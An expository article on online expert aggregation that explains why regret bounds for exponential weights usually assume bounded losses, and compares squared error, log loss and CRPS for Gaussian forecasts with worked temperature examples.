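# Why regret bounds for combining expert forecasts usually need bounded losses, and which methods work for Gaussian forecast errors

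## Expert aggregation, regret and Gaussian forecasts

Prediction with expert advice, or expert aggregation, is the part of machine learning that deals with combining forecasts as they arrive in sequence. In each round, several sources, called experts, forecast the same quantity. A method, called the learner, merges their forecasts into one, observes the outcome and adjusts the weight it gives each expert. The subject took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its central results guarantee that, whatever the data, the learner's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most a stated amount. Most of these guarantees assume that the loss in any single round is bounded. Gaussian (normally distributed) forecast errors can be arbitrarily large, yet Gaussian forecasts are common in applied work.

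### The game, round by round

There are N experts and T rounds. Round t goes as follows.

1. Each expert i announces a forecast.
2. The learner sees all N forecasts, chooses weights p_{t,i} that are non-negative and add up to one, and issues a combined forecast. The simplest choice is the weighted average.
3. The outcome y_t arrives.
4. Expert i incurs a loss l_{t,i}, a number that measures how bad its forecast was. The learner incurs a loss for its own forecast and sets the weights for round t + 1.

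An expert can be any source of forecasts. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, suggest that it might be another learning algorithm or a person with private information. The learner sees only the advice, not the data behind it. For the experiments in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) used bookmakers as experts and converted their betting odds into probabilities.

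### Regret

The regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight:

R_T = (sum of the learner's losses) − min_i (l_{1,i} + … + l_{T,i}).

Suppose two experts, A and B, forecast the noon temperature in °C on three days. The loss is the squared error, and a naive learner gives each expert half the weight every day.

| Day | A | B | Outcome | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner's forecast | Learner's loss |
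|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 21.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 18 | | 6.5 |

Expert A has the smallest total loss, so the regret is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. Regret compares the learner with a single expert over all the days, so it doesn't matter that B forecast better on day 2. Regret can also be negative. If the outcome on day 1 had been 20, each expert would have lost 1 and the learner 0, so the regret for that day would have been −1.

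On day 1 the learner lost 4, although the average of the two experts' losses was 5. The difference of 1 is the weighted variance of the two forecasts. For squared error, the loss of the average forecast always equals the average loss minus this variance. Some theory defines the learner's loss as the average loss, Σ p_{t,i} l_{t,i}, instead of the loss of the average forecast. For any loss that is convex in the forecast, a regret bound on the average loss also holds for the average forecast.

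Methods for combining expert forecasts aim for small regret because no method can guarantee a small loss without assumptions about the data. If all the experts are ten degrees too warm every day, any weighted average of their forecasts is also ten degrees too warm. For a learner that depends entirely on expert advice, the most one can reasonably guarantee is that it does nearly as well as the best expert, and Haussler and colleagues allow it a large loss only when no expert is good. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average gap per round between the learner's loss and the best expert's loss shrinks to zero or below.

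Vovk and Zhdanov use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened and never exceeds 2. They give a learner whose total loss, after every round of any sequence, exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most ln N, and they prove that no learner can guarantee a smaller gap. With eight bookmakers and 6,473 English football matches, the bound was ln 8, about 2.1, for the total over all the matches.

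Some work measures regret against the best fixed weighted average of the experts in hindsight. This comparator is harder than the best single expert because putting all the weight on one expert is itself a weighted average. *AdaWeather* (2026), a method for mixing probabilistic weather forecasts online, has a guarantee against this comparator. Unless another comparator is named, regret means regret against the best single expert.

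### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm starts from equal weights and, after each round, multiplies every expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), then rescales so that the weights add up to one:

p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i} exp(−η l_{t,i}) / Σ_j p_{t,j} exp(−η l_{t,j}).

The number η > 0 is the learning rate. Some papers call the rule Hedge, others the exponentially weighted average.

This example uses η = 0.1 and the temperatures above. On day 1 the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the losses are 1 and 9. Expert A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.1) = 0.452 and B's becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.9) = 0.203. Dividing by their sum, 0.656, gives 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. The forecast for day 2 is 0.69 × 17 + 0.31 × 16 = 16.69, which is slightly worse than the plain average because B was right that day. After day 2, A's weight falls to 0.67. On day 3 the forecast is 21.0, compared with 21.5 for the plain average.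 The three losses are 4, 0.48 and 0.99, which total 5.47. The regret is 3.47, compared with 4.5 for equal weights.

The forecaster does not need to store past losses, because the round-by-round update gives the same weights as setting each weight in proportion to exp(−η × total past loss) (*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, 2017). After day 2 the totals are 2 and 9, and e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.9)) is again 0.67. Only differences between the experts' losses matter, so adding 5 to both losses on some day would not change the weights.

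If η is too small, the weights stay almost equal, and if it is too large, the learner just follows the expert with the smallest total loss so far. The right η also depends on the scale of the losses. Squared errors are 3.24 times as large in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, so η = 0.1 in Fahrenheit acts like η = 0.324 in Celsius. Textbook formulas for η therefore use the largest possible loss, but squared Gaussian errors have no upper bound.

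Météo-France has for several years used Bernstein Online Aggregation, a close relative of exponential weights, to forecast the temperature two metres above the ground. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, tested several such algorithms at 33 French stations on data from 2020 to 2023. The eleven experts were three numerical weather models, statistically corrected versions of those models, and five quantiles from a corrected ensemble. Exponential weights with a learning rate that adapts to the data had a root mean squared error of 1.27 °C, compared with 1.41 °C for the plain average and 1.37 °C for the best single expert, picked in hindsight for each station and lead time. Its regret against the best single expert was therefore negative, but the best fixed weighted average in hindsight had a lower error, 1.23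 °C.

Two algorithms with more refined regret bounds did worse than exponential weights in the same test, with errors of 1.31 and 1.38 °C. A regret bound limits how badly a method can do, but it is a poor guide to which method will do best on a given data set. Pfitzner and colleagues also remark that theory that assumes an opponent trying to make the learner fail is too pessimistic for temperature, since temperatures are not chosen to make forecasts fail.

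The gains from online expert aggregation are not always large. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French national electricity load a day ahead from three weather forecasts. In 2024 the root mean squared error was 1,000 MW for the best single source, 957 MW for the plain average and 958 MW for online expert aggregation. They settled on weights fixed in advance, which did slightly better than equal weights in 2023 and slightly worse in 2024.

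### Gaussian forecasts and three ways to score them

In the electricity study each weather source leads to more than a single number. It yields a Gaussian forecast: a mean m, the centre of the bell curve, and a standard deviation s, its width. The forecast gives the outcome y the probability density

f(y) = exp(−(y − m)²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)).

Three losses are in common use for such a forecast.

**Squared error**, (y − m)², looks only at the mean.

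**Log loss** is minus the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome, which for a Gaussian is

½ ln(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The first term increases with the forecaster's stated width, and the second increases with the error relative to that width. Log loss can be negative because a narrow density can exceed 1 at its peak. A change of units adds the same constant to every expert's loss, so it leaves regret unchanged.

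**CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole cumulative distribution function F of the forecast with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and integrates the squared gap:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form leads quickly to a formula for the Gaussian case, and *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) gives the steps. Write z = (y − m)/s, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then E|X − y| = s[2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1)]. The difference X − X′ is Gaussian with variance 2s², so E|X − X′| = 2s/√π. Together,

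CRPS = s [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

When the outcome is far from the mean, CRPS is close to |y − m| − s/√π, so it grows linearly with the error, while the other two losses grow with its square. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that CRPS has the same units as the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single point. They write scores as rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign. CRPS is the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

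To see how the losses differ, let two experts both forecast a mean of 20 °C, one with s = 1 and the other with s = 3.

| Outcome | Loss | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20.5 | log loss | 1.04 | 2.03 |
| 20.5 | CRPS | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 23 | squared error | 9 | 9 |
| 23 | log loss | 5.42 | 2.52 |
| 23 | CRPS | 2.44 | 1.81 |

The two experts always have the same squared error. Log loss and CRPS are lower for the confident forecast when it is nearly right and lower for the cautious one when both miss by three degrees, and log loss penalises misplaced confidence much more heavily. All three losses are "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the distribution they believe the outcome follows. Under log loss and CRPS, only that distribution minimises it (for CRPS, among distributions with a finite mean), whereas under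 squared error any distribution with the same mean scores equally well.

### What a guarantee may assume

Regret bounds for unbounded losses differ mainly in their assumptions. Some need none, some need assumptions about the noise in the outcomes, and others need assumptions about the experts.

An *individual-sequence guarantee* holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, with no probability model. Vovk and Zhdanov's ln N regret bound is one example, obtained with the help of a bounded loss. Such guarantees also exist for squared error with no known bound on the loss. *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (2025) gives a regret bound of order (ln N + 1) times the largest loss that any expert has suffered. This bound depends on the data, and with Gaussian errors the largest loss slowly grows with the number of rounds.

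A *restricted-noise guarantee* puts few or no limits on the experts but limits the size of the outcomes or losses on average. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, study squared error with forecasts between −Y and Y. They assume that, given the past, the expected square of the outcome is at most σ. The expected regret is then at most of order (Y² + σ) ln(NT). A Gaussian outcome with mean μ and variance v satisfies this condition whenever μ² + v ≤ σ, even though the outcome itself is unbounded. The guarantee holds only on average over the noise, so regret on a particular sequence may be higher. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, weaken the assumption further, to a bound on the expected (1 + ε)-th power of the absolute loss for some ε between 0 and 1. This is useful for losses with heavier tails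 than Gaussian errors produce, such as those from financial returns.

An *expert-model guarantee* requires the strongest assumptions. *Kalman Recursions Aggregated Online* (Adjakossa, Goude and Wintenberger, 2020) requires every expert to be a Kalman filter, a recursive method that estimates a hidden, drifting state from noisy observations. It also requires the outcomes to fit the Gaussian models behind all the filters at once. Under these assumptions, the outcomes may be unbounded, and the regret bound holds with probability one, not just on average. If the experts' forecasts stay within a distance D of the outcome's conditional mean and the learner starts from equal weights, the regret is at most 2D² ln N. This regret is measured in conditional risks, which are expected losses given everything observed before the round. The paper notes that the usual condition, that forecasts stay within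 D of the outcome itself, never holds in its Gaussian setting, and that real observations are very unlikely to satisfy its model. On electricity consumption data, where the assumptions certainly fail, the method still improved on the established aggregation algorithms it was compared with, a result that the theorem does not explain.

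## Where the standard proofs use a bound on the loss

The usual regret proofs for exponential weights don't compare the learner with the best expert directly. They go through an intermediate quantity, the mix loss, which in round t is

m_t = −(1/η) ln Σ_i p_{t,i} exp(−η l_{t,i}).

The mix loss is an average of the experts' losses that leans towards the smaller ones. When η is close to zero it is nearly the ordinary weighted average, and as η grows it approaches the smallest loss in the round. The learner need not have any forecast that achieves it. It is a bookkeeping device that splits the regret into two parts:

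regret = (total mix loss − best expert's total loss) + (learner's total loss − total mix loss).

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) bounds the two parts separately, which makes it easy to see that the loss range B is used only in the second.

### The mix losses stay close to the best expert

Let L_{t,i} be expert i's total loss after t rounds, and let W_t be the average over the N experts of exp(−η L_{t,i}), so that W_0 = 1. The weights in round t are exp(−η L_{t−1,i}) divided by N W_{t−1}. Putting them into the definition of the mix loss gives

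m_t = −(1/η) ln(W_t / W_{t−1}).

When the T mix losses are added up, every intermediate W cancels, and the total is −(1/η) ln W_T. Since W_T is an average of N positive numbers, it is at least 1/N times the largest of them, which belongs to the best expert. If L* is the best expert's total loss, then W_T ≥ (1/N) exp(−η L*), and therefore

m_1 + … + m_T ≤ L* + (ln N)/η.

This step works for every η > 0 and for losses of any size, negative ones included.

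The three days of temperature forecasts from the previous section, with η = 0.1, give these numbers:

| Day | Mix loss | Weighted average of the experts' losses | Loss of the weighted average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.22 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| Total | 7.09 | 8.68 | 5.47 |

Expert A's total loss was 2 and (ln 2)/0.1 is 6.93, so the mix losses could have added up to at most 8.93. The weighted average of the losses is never below the mix loss, but the loss of the average forecast can be, and here it is on all three days. The two standard regret bounds correspond to the last two columns. One limits how far the average loss can rise above the mix loss, and the other relies on conditions under which the loss of the learner's own forecast is no higher than the mix loss.

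### The general bound

If the learner's loss is the weighted average Σ p_{t,i} l_{t,i}, and the experts' losses in each round lie in an interval of length B, then by Hoeffding's lemma the average loss exceeds the mix loss by at most ηB²/8.

The proof treats the loss as a random variable X that takes the value l_{t,i} with probability p_{t,i}. Let K(η) = ln E[exp(−ηX)], so that the mix loss is −K(η)/η. At η = 0, K is zero and its slope is −E[X]. Its second derivative at any η is the variance of X under reweighted probabilities. X still lies in an interval of length B, so this variance is at most B²/4, the value reached when half the probability is at each end. Taylor's theorem then gives K(η) ≤ −ηE[X] + η²B²/8, and dividing by −η gives the lemma.

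The only randomness here is an imaginary draw of one expert according to the learner's weights. The outcomes can be anything, so the result is an individual-sequence guarantee. Adding the two parts of the regret over T rounds gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηTB²/8.

A small η makes the first term large and a large η the second. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T)/B, which is also where their sum is smallest, and the bound becomes

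regret ≤ B√(T ln N / 2).

Hoeffding's lemma uses B to limit the variance of the losses across the experts, and the learner needs to know B before the first round to compute η. The learner also needs to know T in advance, but that is a smaller problem, because it can guess a horizon and restart with a doubled guess whenever the horizon runs out. Restarting worsens the constant, as de Rooij and colleagues note. They also point out that the regret bound matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret for losses between 0 and 1, so a better proof could not remove the square root of T for losses in general.

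*Non-Exponentially Weighted Aggregation* (Alquier, 2021) uses the bound at a corresponding point in a different proof. It derives exponential weights as the solution of an optimisation problem, in which the learner minimises past loss plus a penalty for moving away from its initial weights. Assuming that losses lie between 0 and L limits how much the learner's average loss can change when its weights shift. The resulting second term is ηL²T, eight times the one from Hoeffding's lemma. Alquier calls uniformly bounded losses a "strong assumption".

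With squared error, B can be large even when the experts nearly agree. Forecasts of 19 °C and 21 °C have squared errors that differ by 4 times the distance between the outcome and 20 °C, so the difference keeps growing as the outcome moves further away. If the outcome is 30 °C, the losses are 121 and 81, a difference of 40.

### A faster bound for squared error

The Hoeffding proof bounds the learner's loss by the average of the experts' losses. This bound is loose for squared error because the loss of the average forecast is smaller than the average loss. If the learner's loss never exceeds the mix loss, the second part of the regret is zero or negative, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η for any number of rounds.

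A loss is η-mixable if, for all expert forecasts and all weights, the learner can make a forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss for every possible outcome. It is η-exp-concave if the weighted average of the forecasts always has this property. The name comes from an equivalent condition, that exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. Concavity means that this function's value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the experts' forecasts. Taking logarithms and dividing by −η then shows that the average forecast's loss is at most the mix loss.

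For squared error the condition takes one line to check. Let g(x) = exp(−η(y − x)²), where x is the forecast and y the outcome. Differentiating twice gives

g″(x) = −2η g(x) [1 − 2η(y − x)²].

The second derivative of g is zero or negative only where 2η(y − x)² ≤ 1. As a function of x, g is a bell curve centred on the outcome y, with standard deviation 1/√(2η). It is concave within one standard deviation of the centre and convex beyond that. For the proof to work, all the forecasts have to lie in the concave part.

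Suppose no expert's error ever exceeds D, so that the loss range is B = D². Then η = 1/(2D²) keeps every forecast inside the inflection points, and

regret ≤ 2D² ln N.

Adjakossa and colleagues use the same second-derivative calculation for the expected squared error, measuring distances from the outcome's conditional mean. Moulin and colleagues state the version for ordinary squared error and note that it requires knowing the largest squared error of any expert in any round.

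With ten experts, 1,000 days and errors of at most 5 °C, the general bound is 25 × √(1,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 848 °C². The faster bound is 50 × ln 10, or about 115 °C², and would be the same after 10,000 days.

Let η = 0.5, so that the bell curve has standard deviation 1, and let two equally weighted experts miss the outcome by 3 and 5 degrees on the same side, outside the inflection points at ±1 degree. The learner forecasts their average, which misses by 4 degrees and has loss 16. The mix loss is 10.4, close to the better expert's loss of 9 plus (ln 2)/0.5. The learner's loss exceeds the mix loss by 5.6 in this one round, but the bound on the total regret over all rounds was supposed to be 1.4.

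In the temperature table η was 0.1, which allows errors of up to √5, or about 2.24 °C. Expert B missed by 3 °C on two days, yet the average forecast's loss was still lower than the mix loss. The condition guarantees that the average forecast's loss is no higher than the mix loss for all weights and forecasts, but this may also hold in a particular round when the condition fails.

### Mixability and exp-concavity on an interval

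When forecasts and outcomes lie between −Y and Y, errors can be as large as 2Y, so squared error is exp-concave for η up to 1/(8Y²), and the plain weighted average has regret at most 8Y² ln N. But squared error on this interval is mixable for η up to 1/(2Y²) (Koolen, *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 12*). A learner that replaces the average with a suitable forecast can therefore guarantee regret of at most 2Y² ln N, a quarter of the previous bound. *Integral Mixability* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2019) gives the same comparison for an interval [l, r], with rates of 1/(2(r − l)²) for exp-concavity and 2/(r − l)² for mixability.

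The right forecast is not the weighted average. The learner computes what the mix loss would be if the outcome were −Y, written m(−Y), and what it would be if the outcome were Y, written m(Y). It then forecasts

(m(−Y) − m(Y)) / (4Y).

Suppose Y = 1 and η = 1/2, and that one expert forecasts 1 with weight 0.8 and another forecasts −1 with weight 0.2. The weighted average is 0.6. The mix losses are m(−1) = 2.35 and m(1) = 0.38, so the formula gives a forecast of 0.49. If the outcome is −1, the weighted average has a loss of 2.56, which exceeds the mix loss of 2.35, while the formula's forecast has a loss of 2.23. If the outcome is 1, the formula's forecast has a loss of 0.26, which is below the mix loss of 0.38.

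On the interval from 0 to 1, the mixability bound is ½ ln N. Haussler and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a fixed fraction less when there are many experts and many rounds. Their proof draws the experts and outcomes at random, with every outcome either 0 or 1. A technical-report version of their paper extends the upper bound, with the same constant ½, to outcomes anywhere in the interval.

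Only the outcomes, not the forecasts, need to lie between −Y and Y. If an expert's forecast falls outside this interval, moving it to the nearest endpoint lowers its loss for every outcome in the interval. The learner can therefore clip the forecasts before combining them, and the bound still holds against the unclipped experts.

The interval bound can also be loose when the experts are accurate. Suppose temperatures vary by 50 °C over a year, but no expert is ever wrong by more than 5 °C. The interval bound, which uses only the range of temperatures, is 1,250 ln N. The bound based on errors is 50 ln N, and the plain weighted average achieves it. Mixability's factor-of-four advantage therefore holds when the interval is all the learner knows.

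Even when the loss is bounded, it has to curve for a regret bound to stay constant as T grows. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows this for the absolute error |x − y| with outcomes −1 and 1. Let one expert forecast −1 and the other 1, with equal weights. Whatever the learner forecasts, its losses under the two possible outcomes add up to at least 2. If both were at most the mix loss, then 2 ≥ e^η + e^(−η), which is false for every η > 0. Haussler and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret for this loss grows at least as fast as √(T ln N), up to a constant factor. Koolen notes that Vovk proved a converse to the mixability bound, so mixability is nearly the exact condition for constant regret.

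### CRPS on an interval

CRPS grows only linearly with the error, like the absolute error. That makes it surprising that it is mixable, but it is, as long as outcomes stay in a known interval [a, b]. V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, prove that CRPS is mixable for η = 2/(b − a), which gives

regret ≤ ((b − a)/2) ln N.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates squared errors over all thresholds u. At each threshold, the forecast probability F(u) and the 0 or 1 it is compared with both lie between 0 and 1, where squared error is mixable for η = 2.

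V'yugin and Trunov divide the interval into d equal cells and treat the forecast as a list of d probabilities. By a known lemma, a sum of d losses, each mixable for η, is mixable for η/d. Each cell has width (b − a)/d, and the integral multiplies its squared error by that width. The two factors of d cancel, so the rate is 2/(b − a) for any d, and the error from dividing the interval goes to zero as d grows. Korotin and colleagues reach the same rate without a grid. They prove that any weighted average of η-mixable losses is η-mixable, and that the learner may combine the forecasts separately at every point.

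For CRPS, the learner's combined distribution function is

F(u) = ½ − ¼ ln [ Σ_i p_i exp(−2F_i(u)²) / Σ_i p_i exp(−2(1 − F_i(u))²) ].

The ordinary mixture Σ p_i F_i(u) also works, but only with η = 1/(2(b − a)), and the bound rises to 2(b − a) ln N. In an experiment with three synthetic experts, V'yugin and Trunov found that the logarithmic formula did better than the mixture when the data distribution switched abruptly between segments. This may be because its higher learning rate lets the weights adapt faster.

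Clipping works for CRPS too. A Gaussian forecast gives some probability to values outside any interval, but if the outcome is certain to lie in [a, b], the learner can set its own distribution function to 0 below a and to 1 above b, so it incurs no loss outside the interval. The regret bound then holds against the full CRPS of Gaussian experts. For temperatures between −30 °C and 50 °C and eight experts, the bound is 40 ln 8, or about 83 °C in total.

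*AdaWeather* uses the same η = 2/(b − a) but measures regret against the best fixed mixture of the experts, a harder comparator. Its regret bound is ((b − a)(N − 1)/2) ln T plus a constant, so it again grows with the length of the interval. The paper calls boundedness "essential" to its bounds and realistic for variables such as temperature.

The rates and bounds for the two losses are:

| Loss | Assumption | Plain weighted average | Best combination rule |
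|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | forecasts and outcomes in [−Y, Y] | η = 1/(8Y²), regret 8Y² ln N | η = 1/(2Y²), regret 2Y² ln N |
| CRPS | outcomes in [a, b] | η = 1/(2(b − a)), regret 2(b − a) ln N | η = 2/(b − a), regret ((b − a)/2) ln N |

If the interval doubles in length, the bound for squared error quadruples while the bound for CRPS doubles.

### What happens when the guess is wrong

A learner that does not know the loss range has to guess. For the general bound the cost of a wrong guess is easy to work out. If the learner sets η as though the range were G when it is really B, the bound becomes

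√(T ln N / 8) × (G + B²/G).

A guess ten times too large or too small multiplies the bound by about five. For the faster squared-error bound, guessing D ten times too large multiplies the bound by 100. If the guess is too small, the faster bound is no longer guaranteed, because some forecasts then fall in the convex part of the bell curve. Only the general bound remains, and its second term grows with T.

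An example shows the effect of guessing too small a bound on the errors. Expert A is 1 °C too warm every day and expert B is 2 °C too warm, so their daily losses are 1 and 4. The learner assumes that errors never exceed D = 2 and uses η = 1/8. It soon gives A nearly all the weight, and its regret after 20 days is 4.9, within the bound of 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5. On day 21 a weather front arrives early, and A is 10 °C too warm while B is still only 2 °C too warm. A's loss of 100 cuts its weight from 0.9994 to 0.011. A needs twelve ordinary days to regain equal weight, and until then the learner mostly follows B, which is worse on ordinary days. By day 60 the learner's regret is about 40. With η = 1/200, the right value for errors up to 10 °C, it would be about 12.

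The smaller rate loses its lead if the rest of the year is uneventful. On day 365 the regret is still about 40 with η = 1/8 but has risen to 87 with η = 1/200, because the weights take months to settle on A at the smaller rate. A learning rate that is too high for the worst day can still do well over a whole year, but the learner no longer has a guarantee.

The main danger is a sequence in which the leading expert keeps changing. De Rooij and colleagues use such a sequence to show how badly a learner can do by always following the expert with the smallest total loss. Multiplied by 100, the losses are 50, 0, 100, 0, 100 and so on for expert A, and 0, 100, 0, 100, 0 and so on for expert B, so whoever is ahead loses 100 in the next round. A learner that assumes losses of at most 1 over 1,000 rounds sets η = 0.074 and puts 98% of its weight on the leader. Its regret is about 47,600, or nearly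 half the maximum loss per round. With the correct range of 100, η is 0.00074, the weights stay near one half, and the regret is about 955, below the bound of 1,862.

After one very large loss, an expert recovers only as fast as it makes up the difference. If it doesn't do so before the data end, the learner never returns to it. Moulin and colleagues credit Orseau and Hutter with the remark that an algorithm may never recover from an update that is too extreme, so it can be better to ignore some losses altogether.

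A guess that is too large has the opposite effect. If the learner combining experts A and B, now without the weather front, assumes errors of up to 50 °C to be safe, η is 1/5,000. After a year in which A was better every day, A's weight has risen only from 0.50 to 0.55. The regret is 427, compared with 456 for a plain average that never updates and 4.9 for η = 1/8. The guarantee still holds, but its bound of 3,466 is too loose to be useful.

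### Which steps need a known bound

| Step or guarantee | What it requires of the loss range |
|---|---|
| Total mix loss at most L* + (ln N)/η | nothing |
| Average loss at most the mix loss plus ηb²/8 in a round with range b | a finite range, which the learner need not know |
| Regret B√(T ln N / 2) | B known before the first round |
| Squared error, regret 2D² ln N | largest error D known before the first round |
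| Squared error, regret 2Y² ln N | interval for the outcomes known before the first round |
| CRPS, regret ((b − a)/2) ln N | interval for the outcomes known before the first round |
| Log loss, regret ln N | nothing |

Korotin and colleagues note that a loss that is mixable for some η is also mixable for every smaller η, so any valid upper bound on the loss will do, though a looser one gives a larger regret bound.

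The second row of the table holds on any data set, Gaussian or not, because a finite number of experts always has a finite range of losses in each round. Write b_t for the range in round t. For every fixed η, the regret on the average loss is then at most (ln N)/η + (η/8)(b_1² + … + b_T²). The η that minimizes this bound depends on all the ranges up to round T, but the learner must issue its first forecast before seeing any of them. Methods that tune η from the losses seen so far, such as the AdaHedge algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues, don't need to know the ranges in advance and require only that they be finite. This approach does not extend the squared-error proofs of faster rates to the whole real line, because no η > 0 makes squared error mixable there.

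Log loss needs no bound because a learner that mixes the experts' densities has a loss exactly equal to the mix loss with η = 1, whatever the outcome.

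## Why Gaussian errors have no bound, and what cannot be guaranteed without one

The regret bounds for squared error and CRPS assume a limit that no error, or no outcome, will exceed. Gaussian errors have no such limit, but the largest error so far grows so slowly that a generous guess at a limit can hold for a very long time. If the outcomes can be anything, any guess can fail, and some guarantees become impossible for every learner.

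### Every fixed bound fails eventually

Suppose an expert's errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any finite bound, each error has some positive probability q of exceeding it in absolute value. The probability that the first T errors all stay within the bound is (1 − q)^T, which tends to zero as T grows, so with probability one some error eventually exceeds the bound.

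| Bound on the error | Chance of breaking it in one round | Average wait, with daily forecasts | Chance of a break within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.27% | 1 year | over 99.9% |
| 4σ | 0.0063% | 43 years | 21% |
| 5σ | 0.000057% | 4,800 years | 0.2% |
| 6σ | 0.0000002% | 1.4 million years | 0.0007% |

The same argument applies to dependent errors if each error, given the past, is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at least σ. The chance of breaking the bound is then at least q in every round, whatever the mean.

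The table's 6σ bound is safe for a single daily forecast only if the errors are Gaussian and σ is known.

### How fast the largest error grows

The largest of n squared errors grows roughly like 2σ² ln n. Its median follows from the same formula as before: it is the level that a single squared error exceeds with probability q, where (1 − q)^n = ½. In units of σ²:

| Number of errors n | 2 ln n | Median of the largest squared error | Level it exceeds with probability 5% |
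|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 24.6 | 29.7 |

For σ = 1.5 °C, the largest error in 1,000 days is typically about 5.1 °C, and in a million days about 7.4 °C.

The simple formula 2σ² ln n is somewhat too high because it leaves out a slowly growing correction. A squared Gaussian error follows a gamma distribution, and Gasull, López-Salcedo and Utzet (2013), in *Maxima of Weibull-like distributions and the Lambert W function*, give the standard constants for the largest of n gamma variables. For squared errors they centre the maximum at

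σ²(2 ln n − ln ln n − ln π).

Adding 0.73σ², for the median of the limiting distribution, gives 11.47σ² for 1,000 errors and 24.59σ² for a million, close to the exact values of 11.51σ² and 24.63σ². The approximation is not always this accurate. The paper grew out of a satellite navigation problem in which a receiver takes the largest of up to a million power readings, and the standard constants were inaccurate there. Convergence to the limiting distribution is also slow for the largest of n ordinary Gaussian variables. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) prove in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* that the gap between the exact and limiting distribution functions is at most 1/ln n, a bound that is still 0.07 for a million variables.

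Such slow growth means that a learner who knows σ can still use the squared-error bound of the previous section, with a small probability of failure. Suppose that all N experts have Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ. One error exceeds D in size with probability at most exp(−D²/(2σ²)). Setting

D² = 2σ² ln(NT/δ)

makes this probability at most δ/(NT), so all NT errors stay within D with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case the plain weighted average with η = 1/(2D²) has

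regret ≤ 2D² ln N = 4σ² ln(NT/δ) ln N.

With σ = 1.5 °C, ten experts, 1,000 days and δ = 1%, D is 7.9 °C and the bound is 286 °C². Over a million days, the bound rises to 429 °C². The argument holds even if the errors are dependent, but it assumes that every expert is unbiased. A biased expert's errors are larger, so D has to be larger too.

### Experts that understate their uncertainty

Suppose an expert's errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ. Reporting s instead of σ raises its expected log loss by

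ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½.

The last term is a constant, the first changes slowly, and the middle one explodes when s is small. The expected CRPS has a simple formula too, √(2/π)·√(s² + σ²) − s/√π. For σ = 1, the extra loss per round is:

| Reported s | Extra log loss | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to a forecast-scoring package, shows the same asymmetry, with log loss penalizing overconfidence much more severely than underconfidence. Under CRPS the asymmetry is reversed. Even an expert that reports s = 0 loses on average only 0.23σ more per round than an honest one, while the extra loss from an excessive s has no limit.

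Understating s also increases the largest loss. For σ = 1, an expert that reports s = 1 typically has a largest log loss of about 13 in a million rounds. Reporting s = 1/3 multiplies the error term by nine, and the largest log loss is then typically about 111.

Bounding the outcomes would not bound the log loss either. An expert that reports a standard deviation of s = 0.01 °C and misses by 1 °C has a log loss of nearly 5,000. If its forecast is exactly right, its log loss is −3.7. As s shrinks toward zero, the first loss grows without limit and the second falls without limit.

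### A far-off outcome under the three losses

For a forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Outcome | Squared error | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 13.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.9 | 9.4 |
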